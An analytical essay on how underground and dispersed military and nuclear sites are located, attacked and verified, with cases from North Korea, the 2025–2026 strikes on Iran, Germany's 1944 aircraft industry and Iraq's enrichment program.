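Published claims about Yongbyon have not helped much. A defector said that the complex had tunnels for hiding equipment from inspectors, but 38 North could not find entrances at the places he had marked. A South Korean newspaper reported a secret enrichment plant at Bungang. Its text put the plant northeast of Yongbyon, but its map showed it to the northwest, where 38 North's analysts found nothing.

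Analysts found a tunnel within Bungang, in a hill only about 24 meters high. It had no visible power line or ventilation, and undisturbed snow lay around the entrance in February 2020. In 2019, American and North Korean negotiators reportedly discussed a suspected enrichment plant in this area, but 38 North thought they probably did not mean this tunnel. The location of the plant, if it exists, remains in dispute.

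Hagap, which the 1998 newspaper report may have described, is the site whose purpose has remained unknown the longest. *Construction at Huichon* (Bogle, 2023) says that work there began in 1991, stopped for years and was still going on 32 years later. Analysts have suspected since 1998 that the site is an enrichment plant. Bogle thinks a national archive is slightly more likely, because new digging at Hagap coincided with work on the gift museum at Myohyang-san, 8 kilometers away. He also argues that an enrichment plant would be redundant now that North Korea has one at Kangson, near Pyongyang. This second argument is weak, because a government that fears bombing might well want a spare plant underground.

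A senior South Korean official named the Sangnam-ni missile base to reporters in March 1999, 20 years before analysts published a detailed study of it. *Undeclared North Korea*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts it among about 20 missile bases that North Korea has never declared. The study used 16 high-resolution images, which show roads with curves wide enough for launchers and a drive-through shelter for servicing missiles. Two openings nearby are probably tunnel entrances, but CSIS could not confirm this because they lie in shadow on a steep slope.

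Nothing in the images identifies the missile. Reports in 1999 named two older types, and later reports named a newer one, the Hwasong-10, which has a range of more than 3,000 kilometers. CSIS accepted the newer type based on reports and interviews as well as images. But the Hwasong-10 failed repeatedly in tests in 2016, and CSIS thought North Korea might replace it. A crew could swap the missiles inside the tunnels without changing anything visible from above.

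### Warheads and missiles in 2025

Two disputes in 2025 were also about what sites contained. One concerned Yongdok-tong, where North Korea tests the conventional explosives used to trigger nuclear weapons. The journalist Ankit Panda wrote in 2020 that American intelligence believed North Korea kept all its warheads in an underground store there. CSIS's *Yongdok-tong Nuclear High Explosives Test Facility* checked three reported entrances against images from 2002 to 2025.

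One location looked like a small quarry, and another appeared to be a minor tunnel. At the most promising, where a United Nations panel also believed there was an entrance, CSIS saw no spoil, heavy vehicles or second exit. A building there stands 1.5 meters from the hillside, where it would hinder trucks trying to reach a tunnel but would also block the view from above. CSIS did not reach a final judgment. It doubted that one store could serve missile units spread across the country, and thought a few separate stores more likely. This is sensible military reasoning, but it does not show where any warhead is.

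The other dispute was over the number of missiles that can reach the United States. On 13 May 2025 the DIA said that North Korea had deployed "10 or fewer" ICBMs. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* found this surprisingly low. North Korea had shown 17 to 21 launchers that looked complete by February 2023, and at least 27 more under construction by May 2024.

Both counts could be right. Some of the launchers may have been mock-ups for parades, or North Korea may have built launchers faster than missiles. It may also have had too few warheads, since outside estimates put its stockpile at about 50, and many of those were probably for shorter-range weapons. The DIA may also have used a strict definition of "deployed". Its reports had treated ICBMs as part of the North Korean force in 2021 but listed none as deployed in October 2024.

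The DIA has secret sources that private analysts lack, and it gave the less alarming estimate here, whereas in 1998 it had taken the more alarming view. Without knowing its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it had counted missiles or had only given less weight to the launchers. The launchers are also an uncertain guide, because North Korea chose which ones to show.

### Why contents matter more in an agreement

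Under a disarmament agreement, North Korea would have to declare its warheads, nuclear material and production plants, and inspectors would have to check whether the declaration was complete. They would start with a quite good existing map of underground sites. A tunnel would not by itself violate the agreement, but every tunnel on the map would be a possible hiding place, because about 50 warheads would fit in one ordinary storage tunnel.

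Suppose that North Korea spread undeclared warheads over five of the 2,500 mapped sites. Finding warheads at one site would be enough to prove a violation, but inspectors who searched 100 sites at random would have only about an 18% chance of doing so. To reach 95%, they would have to search about 1,100. At three days per site, the time inspectors spent at Kumchang-ri, ten teams would need nearly a year. Many sites are smaller and would take less time, but North Korea could move the warheads during the search.

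Good intelligence about where to look would improve these odds. Contact with North Korean officials can help produce it, and Kim (2025), in *Intelligence Community's Role in Dealing with North Korea*, writes that American understanding of the country deepened each time officials met their North Korean counterparts. Inspections could still fail if North Korea has an enrichment plant that nobody has located, perhaps in an ordinary building above ground. At known sites, inspectors would need a right of access that did not depend on a new payment each time.

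They could also check how much material North Korea had made, much as START monitors counted missiles at the factory. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, but inconsistencies in samples from Yongbyon suggested that it had made more. According to Froscher, American satellites then located camouflaged sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. The composition of the waste could have helped to establish how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA knew where the sites were and asked to examine them. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than agree, and the 1994 Agreed Framework postponed the question.

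## Attacks on Fordow and on Iran's missile tunnels

Unlike North Korea's tunnels, Iran's have been attacked in two modern bombing campaigns. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. On 28 February 2026 they began a longer war, in which they also attacked dozens of tunnel complexes that held missiles and launchers. The attackers already knew where most of these sites were, but they still had to reach what was inside and then work out how much of it they had destroyed.

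### What bombs can do to a buried site

An attacker who knows a site's location can try to break through the rock, shake the chamber hard enough to wreck it or its machines, or block the openings that supply it.

Breaking through takes a penetrator, a heavy, narrow bomb with a thick steel case that burrows into the ground before it explodes. The largest is the American Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), which weighs about 13,600 kilograms and is about 0.8 meters wide. A rough estimate of how deep such a bomb can go comes from setting its energy of motion equal to the work of pushing through the ground:

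D = mv²/(2σA)

D is the depth, m is the bomb's mass, v is its speed on impact, A is its cross-section, and σ is the average pressure with which the ground resists it. At an impact speed of 300 meters a second, the bomb would stop after about 61 meters in ground that resists with 20 megapascals, and after about 12 meters in rock that resists five times as strongly. The formula leaves out a good deal, including damage to the bomb, but a penetration figure is clearly of little use unless the material is specified. A second bomb can follow the first into the same hole, but it has to land on almost the same spot, and loose rock in the hole absorbs some of its energy.

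A bomb that stops short of a buried chamber can still damage it, because the explosion sends a shock wave through the rock that may break slabs off the chamber's walls and ceiling. Even a shock that only cracks the ceiling could destroy delicate machines such as centrifuges, which have thin, fast-spinning rotors. The distance at which an explosion produces a shock of a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so doubling that distance takes eight times as much explosive. For the deepest targets, American planners therefore turned to nuclear weapons such as the B61-11.

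Every working underground site also needs entrances, air and electricity. At Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, Israeli aircraft destroyed a substation, the main power building and the backup generators on 13 June 2025, according to *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, an account of the air campaign from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges underground. Later satellite images showed that bombs had also hit the underground halls directly.

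Closing an entrance is much easier than reaching a deep hall, but it may leave everything inside intact. If rubble fills 20 meters of a tunnel 6 meters wide and 6 meters high, the owner has to remove 720 cubic meters. A crew that clears 60 cubic meters an hour would finish in 12 hours, assuming no more rock falls and nobody bombs the crew. A launcher sealed inside can't be used in the meantime. Sealing the tunnel may be enough for an attacker who needs a week without launches, but an attacker who wants to disarm the owner has to come back repeatedly or destroy the launcher.

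### Fordow, from exposure to attack

Iran built Fordow in secret inside a mountain near Qom. On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence, four days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new enrichment plant. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years.

Iran had not yet enriched any uranium at Fordow, so the argument about the plant's purpose rested largely on its size. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. President Barack Obama argued that a plant of this size did not fit a peaceful program. Inspectors first entered in October 2009. Their visit established what the halls were for, a question that had remained open at Tarhunah, and roughly how Iran had laid them out.

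Israel could not reach those halls by itself. Published estimates put them about 80 to 90 meters underground, and the most powerful penetrator in Israel's air force was the GBU-28, which American officials had once hoped would be enough for Tarhunah. FPRI found no sign that Israel attacked Fordow in the first nine days of the war.

Early on 22 June, six American B-2 bombers dropped 12 MOPs on Fordow, the first use of the bomb in combat. A seventh B-2 dropped two on the main enrichment hall at Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at surface buildings at Isfahan. The next day Israeli aircraft hit Fordow's access roads and one of its entrances to keep Iranian forces away from the site.

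Even the MOP probably could not have dug through that much hard rock by itself. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, told reporters on 26 June that the bombers had aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack. By Caine's account, the first bomb at each shaft broke the concrete, and the next four fell down the shaft and exploded, sending the blast through the tunnels. He credited specialists in a Pentagon agency who had studied the site since 2009. If his account is right, the plant's need for fresh air gave the attackers a way past most of the rock, but they needed detailed knowledge of the interior to use it.

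### How badly did the bombs damage the plant?

Commercial satellites could photograph the holes in the mountain but not the underground halls. On the day of the strike, Caine said early assessments indicated "extremely severe damage and destruction" at all three sites, while President Donald Trump said the United States had obliterated them. Two days later, news organizations reported a preliminary assessment by the DIA, made with low confidence, that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. CIA Director John Ratcliffe replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July, the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years.

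Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, conceded on 26 June that the country's facilities had suffered serious damage. This is useful evidence, but a government that wants the bombing to stop has some reason to overstate the damage. Grossi expected very significant damage at Fordow because the explosions were large and centrifuges are sensitive to vibration. FPRI concluded that the plants at Fordow and Natanz had probably been severely damaged or destroyed, in agreement with an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear sites.

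These assessments conflict less than they appear to, because some are about the condition of the halls and others are about how soon Iran could make a bomb. Fordow's centrifuges were probably wrecked or at least unusable. How much that delayed Iran depended on whether it had other centrifuges and whether its enriched uranium had survived, and the twelve bombs dropped on Fordow could not determine either.

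### What inspectors could verify afterward

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. They returned to Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr in late August, and over the following months Iran let them into almost all the nuclear facilities unaffected by the attacks but none of those that had been attacked. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report dated 27 February 2026, the IAEA noted activity at Fordow and Natanz in satellite images but could not confirm its purpose.

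As of 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. With further enrichment, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. In the chemical form Iran stored, it would weigh only about 650 kilograms without its containers, so a few trucks could carry all of it.

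Some of this uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The June 2025 strikes hit at least two of the four visible entrances there, but the bombers dropped no MOPs on the tunnels. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the 60% enriched uranium probably survived. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the IAEA still believed the stocks were at Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, although Iran could have moved them within those sites.

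In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Blocking the entrances had made any attempt to recover the uranium easier to notice, since Iran would have to dig and bring in trucks. But an image of a truck does not show whether it is carrying uranium, digging equipment or nothing. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month, but by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

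Inspectors had lost track of Iran's centrifuges much earlier. The IAEA lost access to the workshops that made them in February 2021, and in June 2022 Iran removed monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) wrote that it could never restore a continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran had made. Even if every centrifuge at Fordow were proven destroyed, the number elsewhere would therefore still be unknown.

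On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which no inspector had ever seen. The IAEA arranged to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Iran later said that the plant had also been attacked, without saying whether it had held nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. Diplomats believed that it was in the tunnel network at Isfahan.

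By then the agency could no longer conclude that Iran was using its declared nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Iran said inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and demanded that the agency keep its findings confidential.

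Iran has an obvious interest in refusing inspectors access, whatever its reasons. But the worry about inspections has some basis, because an inspector's account of which tunnel holds the uranium would also be very useful to anyone planning to bomb it. The attacks almost certainly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich. After them, however, nobody outside Iran could locate with confidence the uranium stock that inspectors had previously checked to within 2% of the estimate.

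### Missile tunnels and the hunt of June 2025

Iran has dozens of underground missile bases, many inside mountains, which it calls "missile cities". Crews can store missiles there and load them onto mobile launchers out of sight. Tunnels appealed to Iran because it had a weak air force and few good air defenses. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran at Sciences Po in Paris, told the Financial Times that the former head of Iran's missile force had drawn on a visit to North Korea's underground sites (article carried by the Irish Times, June 2026).

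During the 12-day war, Israel kept armed drones over western and central Iran at all times. The drones found and struck mobile launchers, some just before their crews were due to fire. Israeli aircraft also hit trucks carrying missiles, soldiers loading launchers, and engineering vehicles restoring damaged launch sites. Israel reported about 1,400 strikes by crewed aircraft and 500 by drones, using some 4,300 weapons, though these totals cover targets of every kind.

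Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said Iran had fully rebuilt its missile arsenal by the time the next war began eight months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*.

### Aircraft at the tunnel mouths

When the 2026 war began, the American and Israeli militaries knew much better where to look for missiles than the coalition had in Iraq. They had spent years locating Iran's missile bases, most of which have buildings, roads and tunnel entrances that satellites can photograph. A Wall Street Journal report from the first week of the war, carried by the Greek news outlet To Vima, described aircraft and drones circling over known bases and attacking when a launcher came out.

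This tactic largely avoids the problem of searching for mobile launchers, because a drone watching a known tunnel can track a launcher from the moment it comes out. Satellite photographs showed several launchers near Shiraz that had been destroyed in a canyon beside their base before they could fire. One was leaking a reddish plume, apparently from its missile's nitric acid.

Surveillance was imperfect. On 1 March a satellite photographed an undamaged launcher on a road near a base at Isfahan, with a fresh crater close by. Sam Lair, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, thought an aircraft had fired at it and missed. By the next day bombers had hit both sets of entrances at the base, but Lair could not tell whether the tunnels had collapsed.

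Bombers concentrated on entrances and surface buildings partly because the United States had few bombs that could reach deeper and Iran had many bases. Speed also mattered because the defenders had a limited number of interceptors, and keeping launchers trapped in the tunnels while the supply lasted left fewer to defend against.

Iran had partly prepared for the attacks by moving some missiles and launchers out of the tunnels before the war and letting local commanders fire without waiting for orders. At Khormuj in the south, it had apparently dug nine crude silos into a mountainside so that crews could launch without driving outside. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organization CNA, said Iran had mostly given up on this design because the silos were hard to reuse.

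Iran fired more than 500 missiles in the first few days, but the rate fell quickly. The American command put the drop at 86% after four days, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed 90% on 19 March. Lair said in the first week that the tunnels had taken away the launchers' main advantage, because the launchers were "no longer mobile, and easier to hit".

### How many launchers were left?

On 11 March the Israeli military said it had put about two-thirds of Iran's launchers out of action, according to *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Israel believed Iran had started with about 500 launchers, both mobile and fixed. It counted about a third as destroyed and another third as too badly damaged to use, which left about 160. The article's opening describes the full two-thirds as lost, although Israel claimed to have destroyed only half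 of those launchers.

Three weeks later, American intelligence agencies thought about half the launchers were intact, according to three people familiar with the assessments cited by CNN's Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. The figure may have included launchers trapped underground but not destroyed. Israeli officials at the time put the operational share at 20–25%, not counting launchers that were buried or stuck in tunnels. A Pentagon spokesman called the CNN report completely wrong but gave no count of his own.

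The two estimates are compatible. If both started from 500 launchers, the United States counted about 250 and Israel 100 to 125. The difference would be accounted for if 125 to 150 launchers were behind blocked entrances. But the agencies may have used different starting totals, and nobody has published a list.

By June, American media were reporting intelligence assessments that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and about 70% of its prewar missiles. A senior Western diplomat in Tehran told the Financial Times that his own estimate was similar. The table shows what each figure covered.

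| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Source of the estimate | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | About one-third of launchers left | Israeli military | Operational launchers, mobile and fixed |
| Early April | 20–25% of launchers left | Israeli officials | Operational launchers, leaving out those buried or trapped |
| Early April | About half of launchers left | US intelligence | Intact launchers, possibly including buried ones |
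| By June | About 70% of launchers left | US intelligence, through American media | Mobile launchers that Iran still had |
| November | 1,500–2,500 missiles | US intelligence | Missiles, with or without a launcher |

The rise from half to 70% probably came from crews digging out and repairing some launchers that analysts had written off, or from analysts revising an estimate that had been too low. Leaving fixed launchers out of the count may also have raised the percentage. Iran is less likely to have built 100 launchers in two months, because launchers are harder to replace than missiles.

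The Israeli figures also suggest diminishing returns from the campaign. They imply a net loss of about 340 launchers in the first 12 days, but only another 35 to 60 in the next three weeks. Because these are net losses, crews may have been returning launchers to service nearly as fast as aircraft disabled others.

No public launcher count seems to have followed the June reports. In November The Wall Street Journal reported the American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. According to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026), the agencies had low confidence in it because they could not tell how many missiles were working, in storage or recoverable from underground. NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles* cites a Western official's separate estimate of at least 1,700 ballistic missiles, with Iran making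 up to 50 more a month.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Ledeen said that 1,500 missiles would be more than half of the prewar stock, which implies that Iran started with fewer than 3,000. But World Israel News also reports that Iran had launched more than 2,200 since 28 February, which brings the total to more than 3,700. Even if Iran had made 50 missiles a month in the eight and a half months since then, about 425 in all, it must have started with nearly 3,300, plus any that bombs destroyed. Either the prewar estimate was too low or the sources were counting different kinds of missile. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that such estimates can deserve very little confidence even when analysts have access to all the secret information.

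### Suppressed or preserved?

The argument that the tunnels failed rests mainly on the drop in missile fire. Iran had hundreds of launchers and wanted to overwhelm Israeli and American defenses with large salvos, but after the first days it could rarely fire them. The photographs from Shiraz confirm that aircraft were hitting real launchers at the tunnel mouths.

A fall in firing is weaker evidence of destruction. Iran may have fired less because it was saving its best missiles, or because the strikes had killed many of its leaders. The rate also never fell to zero. Lair said it settled at a few dozen missiles a day. In March, Israel hoped to soon eliminate 95% of the launch capability aimed at its territory. Even 5% of 500 launchers could fire 25 missiles a day if each fired once.

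Residents near the bases described launches from the same mountains within hours of a bombing. One Yazd resident said Iran kept firing from there until moments before the ceasefire, after about 40 days of attacks. A government insider claimed that the Yazd base reached 500 meters into the granite and operated throughout the war. The insider has reason to exaggerate, and a resident who sees a launch cannot tell which entrance the launcher used. However, Grajewski observed the same pattern of strikes and launches. She suggested that the Iranians were digging very fast, repairing their equipment, or using decoys to draw the bombs. If decoys explain much of the pattern, Israel's March total of launchers includes some decoys.

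Keeping many tunnels shut requires a large, continuous effort. If Iran has 40 bases with three entrances each, and a crew can reopen an entrance in 12 hours, the attackers would have to hit each entrance twice a day to keep all 120 closed. That is 240 strikes a day, about two-thirds of the American rate in the first 33 days of the war, when the United States struck about 12,300 targets, or roughly 370 a day. If the attackers hit each entrance only once every three days, it would be open five-sixths of the time. American and Israeli aircraft increasingly bombed the bulldozers, which slows the digging. Keeping a drone overhead uses fewer bombs, but according to Eveleth it works best near Iran's western borders. Bases farther inside the country are harder to keep under watch.

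In Iraq in 1991, the coalition also claimed to have destroyed far more launchers than it could later confirm, and the launch rate dropped early in the war. But pilots there were searching open desert for vehicles that had no known base, and they often could not find a launcher even after seeing it fire. Over Iran, drones could wait at a tunnel mouth for a launcher to emerge, and commercial images confirm that some of the attacks succeeded. In 2026 the attackers were mainly uncertain about the launchers that stayed inside. Iraq had relied almost entirely on not being found, whereas Iran accepted that its bases would be easy to find and relied on rock to protect what was inside them.

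By June, Lair thought that the strikes had suppressed the missile force during the heaviest fighting, but that the tunnels had preserved a large part of it over a longer period. This seems the best reading of the public evidence. The tunnels served Iran badly in the first week, when it needed to fire large salvos and its launchers had to pass through entrances that the enemy was watching. They became much more useful once the bombing slowed, because crews could reopen the entrances and assemble new missiles from parts stored before the war.

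## Spreading production over many places

In 2026, Iran relied on rock to protect missile bases that its attackers could already locate. A state that disperses production accepts that searchers will find some of its sites and counts on them to miss others. Dispersal usually works much better against an attacker than against a treaty verifier.

### Ten sites instead of one

Suppose that a state can build either one large plant or ten small ones, and that a searcher has an independent 20% chance of finding each site. With one plant, an attacker and a verifier both have a 20% chance of success. With ten, the figures are:

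P(at least one found) = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Expected share found = 20%, or two sites

P(all ten found) = 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

Dispersal therefore almost rules out an attack on the whole program, but it more than quadruples the verifier's chance of finding a violation.

The state can avoid this penalty if the small sites are much harder to find than the large one. If each of ten sites has only a 2% chance of discovery, the verifier's chance of finding at least one is about 18%, slightly lower than with a single plant. A workshop making small parts in an ordinary industrial building might be that hard to find. A missile assembly plant probably would not be, because each of the ten plants would still have to handle full-size missiles.

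The searcher's chances also improve with time because a factory, unlike the mobile launchers in Iraq, usually stays where it is, so an analyst can keep adding to a list of sites. If the searcher gets a new 20% chance of finding each site every year, the chance of having found all ten after five years is about 2%, which is still low but nearly 200,000 times the chance after one year.

### When one site leads to another

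Sites in the same program often buy from the same suppliers, exchange parts by road or rail, share specialists and report to the same headquarters. A customs record may list several delivery addresses, and an engineer who defects may have worked at three plants. Sites that shared one AI training run would also have to exchange data.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the searcher obtains a list of all ten addresses, and that otherwise the odds are the same as before. The attacker's chance of finding every site rises from one in ten million to about one in ten. The verifier's chance of finding at least one rises only from 89% to 90%, although with the list the verifier would also learn how large the violation was. A state that fears attack therefore has good reason to keep each site's staff from learning about the others, even though this makes the program harder to manage.

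### Copying plants and splitting stages

A state can duplicate a plant, so that each copy makes the whole product, or split the work, so that each plant handles one stage. The table compares these layouts, assuming that each site again has a 20% chance of being found, that the attacker destroys every site it finds, and that the owner has no spare parts in stock.

| Layout | Attacker can stop all production | Verifier finds at least one site |
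|---|---|---|
| One complete plant | 20% | 20% |
| Ten complete plants | 1 in 10 million | 89% |
| Ten stages, one plant for each | 89% | 89% |
| Five stages, two plants for each | 18% | 89% |

Splitting the stages of production among plants without duplicating them is the worst choice under attack, because losing any one plant stops production. But duplicating the whole production line is expensive, and some stages need rare machines or skills. Most programs combine splitting with duplication and leave some stages with only one or two plants.

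### German aircraft factories in 1944

Germany's aircraft industry is an unusually well-documented case because after the war American investigators could visit the factories, question the managers and read the records. Their findings are in the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947).

The industry entered the war with about twice the capacity it needed, since most factories worked a single shift. The German Air Ministry completed a study of full dispersal in 1942, but the High Command disliked such a defensive plan and industrialists considered it inefficient. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers with fighter escorts attacked targets deep inside Germany for several days in a row.

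The official in charge planned to divide the work of 27 main airframe plants among 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 by the end of the war. Engine makers moved the work of 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944. The plan called for more than one source for each part. When bombs knocked out Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies in May 1944, for example, a government committee supplied the company from the reserves of two other firms that built the same fighter.

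Dispersal made the Allies' search much harder. The US Strategic Bombing Survey judged Allied intelligence on the German aircraft industry reasonably good through 1943 but found that it deteriorated once the factories scattered. The Allies estimated that Germany would produce 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but the German air force received 39,807. Analysts also misread photographs and trusted unreliable sources, so dispersal explains only part of the error.

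Messerschmitt's forest factories were a clearer success. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people made wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter in green-roofed wooden buildings under the treetops. Allied photo interpreters noticed jets using the nearby highway as a runway, and fighters destroyed many of the aircraft parked beside it, but the Allies never located any of the forest factories. They had only a few months to look, since Germany built these factories late in the war.

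The Survey estimated that bombing reduced German aircraft production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany produced 53,000. It attributed roughly half of the loss to direct damage and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. By that estimate, dispersal prevented the production of about one in eight of the 71,000 aircraft Germany could have built. The Survey thought Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had left the factories where they were.

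Production rose sharply in the first half of 1944. German officials had planned the increase six to nine months earlier, and the industry had plenty of unused capacity, so the rise does not show that dispersed factories were efficient.

### The stages that were hard to scatter

Small workshops were suited to making wings, tails and fuselage sections, but aircraft makers depended on a few specialized shops to forge crankshafts, make propeller blades and cast complicated parts for jet engines. They also needed jigs, the heavy frames that hold parts precisely in place during assembly.

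The Survey concluded that the Allies should have bombed such places instead of concentrating on final assembly. This advice is sensible, but it came with hindsight, and the attacks on ball-bearing plants are a reason for caution. The raid on Schweinfurt cut bearing production heavily but did not cause a critical shortage in aircraft factories, because they had large stocks, engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings, and other plants increased their output. A stage with few plants is therefore a weak point only if stocks and substitutes cannot cover the loss until production resumes.

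Jigs also limited how far the industry could spread. Each factory checked its jigs against a master jig, which it regularly sent away to be compared with a central one. Without these checks, a wing from one workshop might not fit a fuselage from another. As rail and road traffic broke down, factories could not always send their master jigs away for comparison.

### What dispersal cost Germany

Karl Frydag, who headed the industry's main committee, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers for jobs such as transport, inspection and materials handling. Each new branch also needed experienced supervisors, who were already scarce because of the army's demands. Toolmakers could not equip so many small plants at once, which partly explains why production fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944. Design changes also had to be sent to far more places. The Survey found some decline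 in quality, but thought it had probably reduced the performance of individual aircraft only slightly.

Dispersal itself interrupted work. Junkers said it had spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal, and that moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen had set that production back three months.

The most damaging drawback of dispersal was its dependence on transport. Some subassemblies came from places several hundred miles apart, and they all had to reach a final assembly plant. The Allies could therefore stop production without finding the workshops, by attacking railways and bridges whose locations they knew. By the end of 1944, attacks on transport had cut off many assembly plants from their engines and parts.

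German planners responded by trying to bring production together again underground and in huge concrete bunkers. Messerschmitt compared the cost of a forest factory at Gauting with that of a tunnel plant at Kematen.

| | Forest factory, Gauting | Underground plant, Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Production space obtained | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
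| Cost | 700,000 Reichsmarks | 4,076,000 Reichsmarks |
| Work lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

The tunnel cost about 13 times as much per square foot of production space, and it would not necessarily have ended the dependence on outside supplies. Daimler-Benz moved engine parts production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where it relied on the local power system. In March 1945 bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and damaged the power cables, the water plant and the access road. The mine suffered no serious damage inside, but by that spring air attacks on local transport had made work there impossible.

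### Iraq's enrichment plants before 1991

Iraq had almost a decade to disperse its nuclear program before the coalition's bombing began, so it could build new plants instead of moving existing ones in a hurry. The dispersal started after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, while Iraq was at war with Iran. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and pursued three enrichment methods at once: electromagnetic separation, chemical separation and gas centrifuges.

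Iraq also duplicated the electromagnetic method, with one plant at Tarmiya and another at Ash Sharqat. Inspectors later estimated that each could have produced 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. An American weapons designer put the amount Iraq needed for a bomb at about 35 kilograms, which the two plants together could have made in roughly 14 months. If an attacker had destroyed one, the other could have made that amount in 28 months. The second plant therefore gave Iraq protection as well as speed, but it added to the cost of a program that employed more than 20,000 people.

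When the air war began in January 1991, the coalition's target list included only two nuclear sites, the research complex at Al Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. Both would have been hard to hide, because Iraq had begun building a Soviet-supplied reactor at Al Tuwaitha in 1963 and a mine has to be where the ore is. The list had grown to eight by the end of the war. By late October, UN inspectors had identified 21 facilities, about a tenth of which had been on the list when the war began.

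Analysts had detected more of the program than this comparison suggests, but they had not identified the purpose of every site. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were already in an American database of possible targets, though not as nuclear plants. Aircraft bombed Ash Sharqat as a suspected missile site. They did not bomb a centrifuge plant at Furat because analysts took it for "a general industrial facility", a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991). Dispersal helped Iraq here mainly by keeping analysts from recognizing what the sites were for, since each was only one part of the program and could look like ordinary industry.

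The incomplete list also made the bombing look more successful than it was. The US General Accounting Office reported that wartime assessments counted 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed. The 21 were only the sites planners had identified across all three categories, and inspectors later found 21 nuclear facilities alone. During the war, Iraq had also moved nuclear fuel or important machinery from known sites into nearby fields. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that the air campaign had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb.

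Iraq was less successful at hiding the existence of its secret enrichment program than at hiding the sites. By late 1990 American intelligence had compelling evidence that Iraq was pursuing enrichment, but did not know where most of the work took place. After the war, on 19 April 1991, Iraq declared that it had no prohibited nuclear materials. Eight days later it admitted only to what it had previously reported to the IAEA and a peaceful research program, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Finding one enrichment plant was enough to disprove this. Inspectors took months to find the rest, even with access on the ground, because Iraq was moving equipment to deceive them.

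### Iran's centrifuge workshops

Iran's centrifuge workshops are harder to verify than Iraq's enrichment plants were, because the workshops make machine parts and need no uranium. Two of the most important parts are rotor tubes, which spin inside the centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. Making them leaves no radioactive traces, so inspectors must either watch production or count the finished parts.

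In June 2021, four months after the IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops, drones attacked one near Karaj, west of Tehran. By early 2022 the agency had reported that Iran was moving centrifuge manufacturing to Isfahan, but independent analysts did not know which building it would use. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) later pointed to a building with a long, low annex like the one at Karaj. If this is the right building, Iran's reuse of a design helped analysts link the two sites. The evidence is only suggestive, because builders added the Isfahan annex in late 2020, before the attack that apparently prompted the move.

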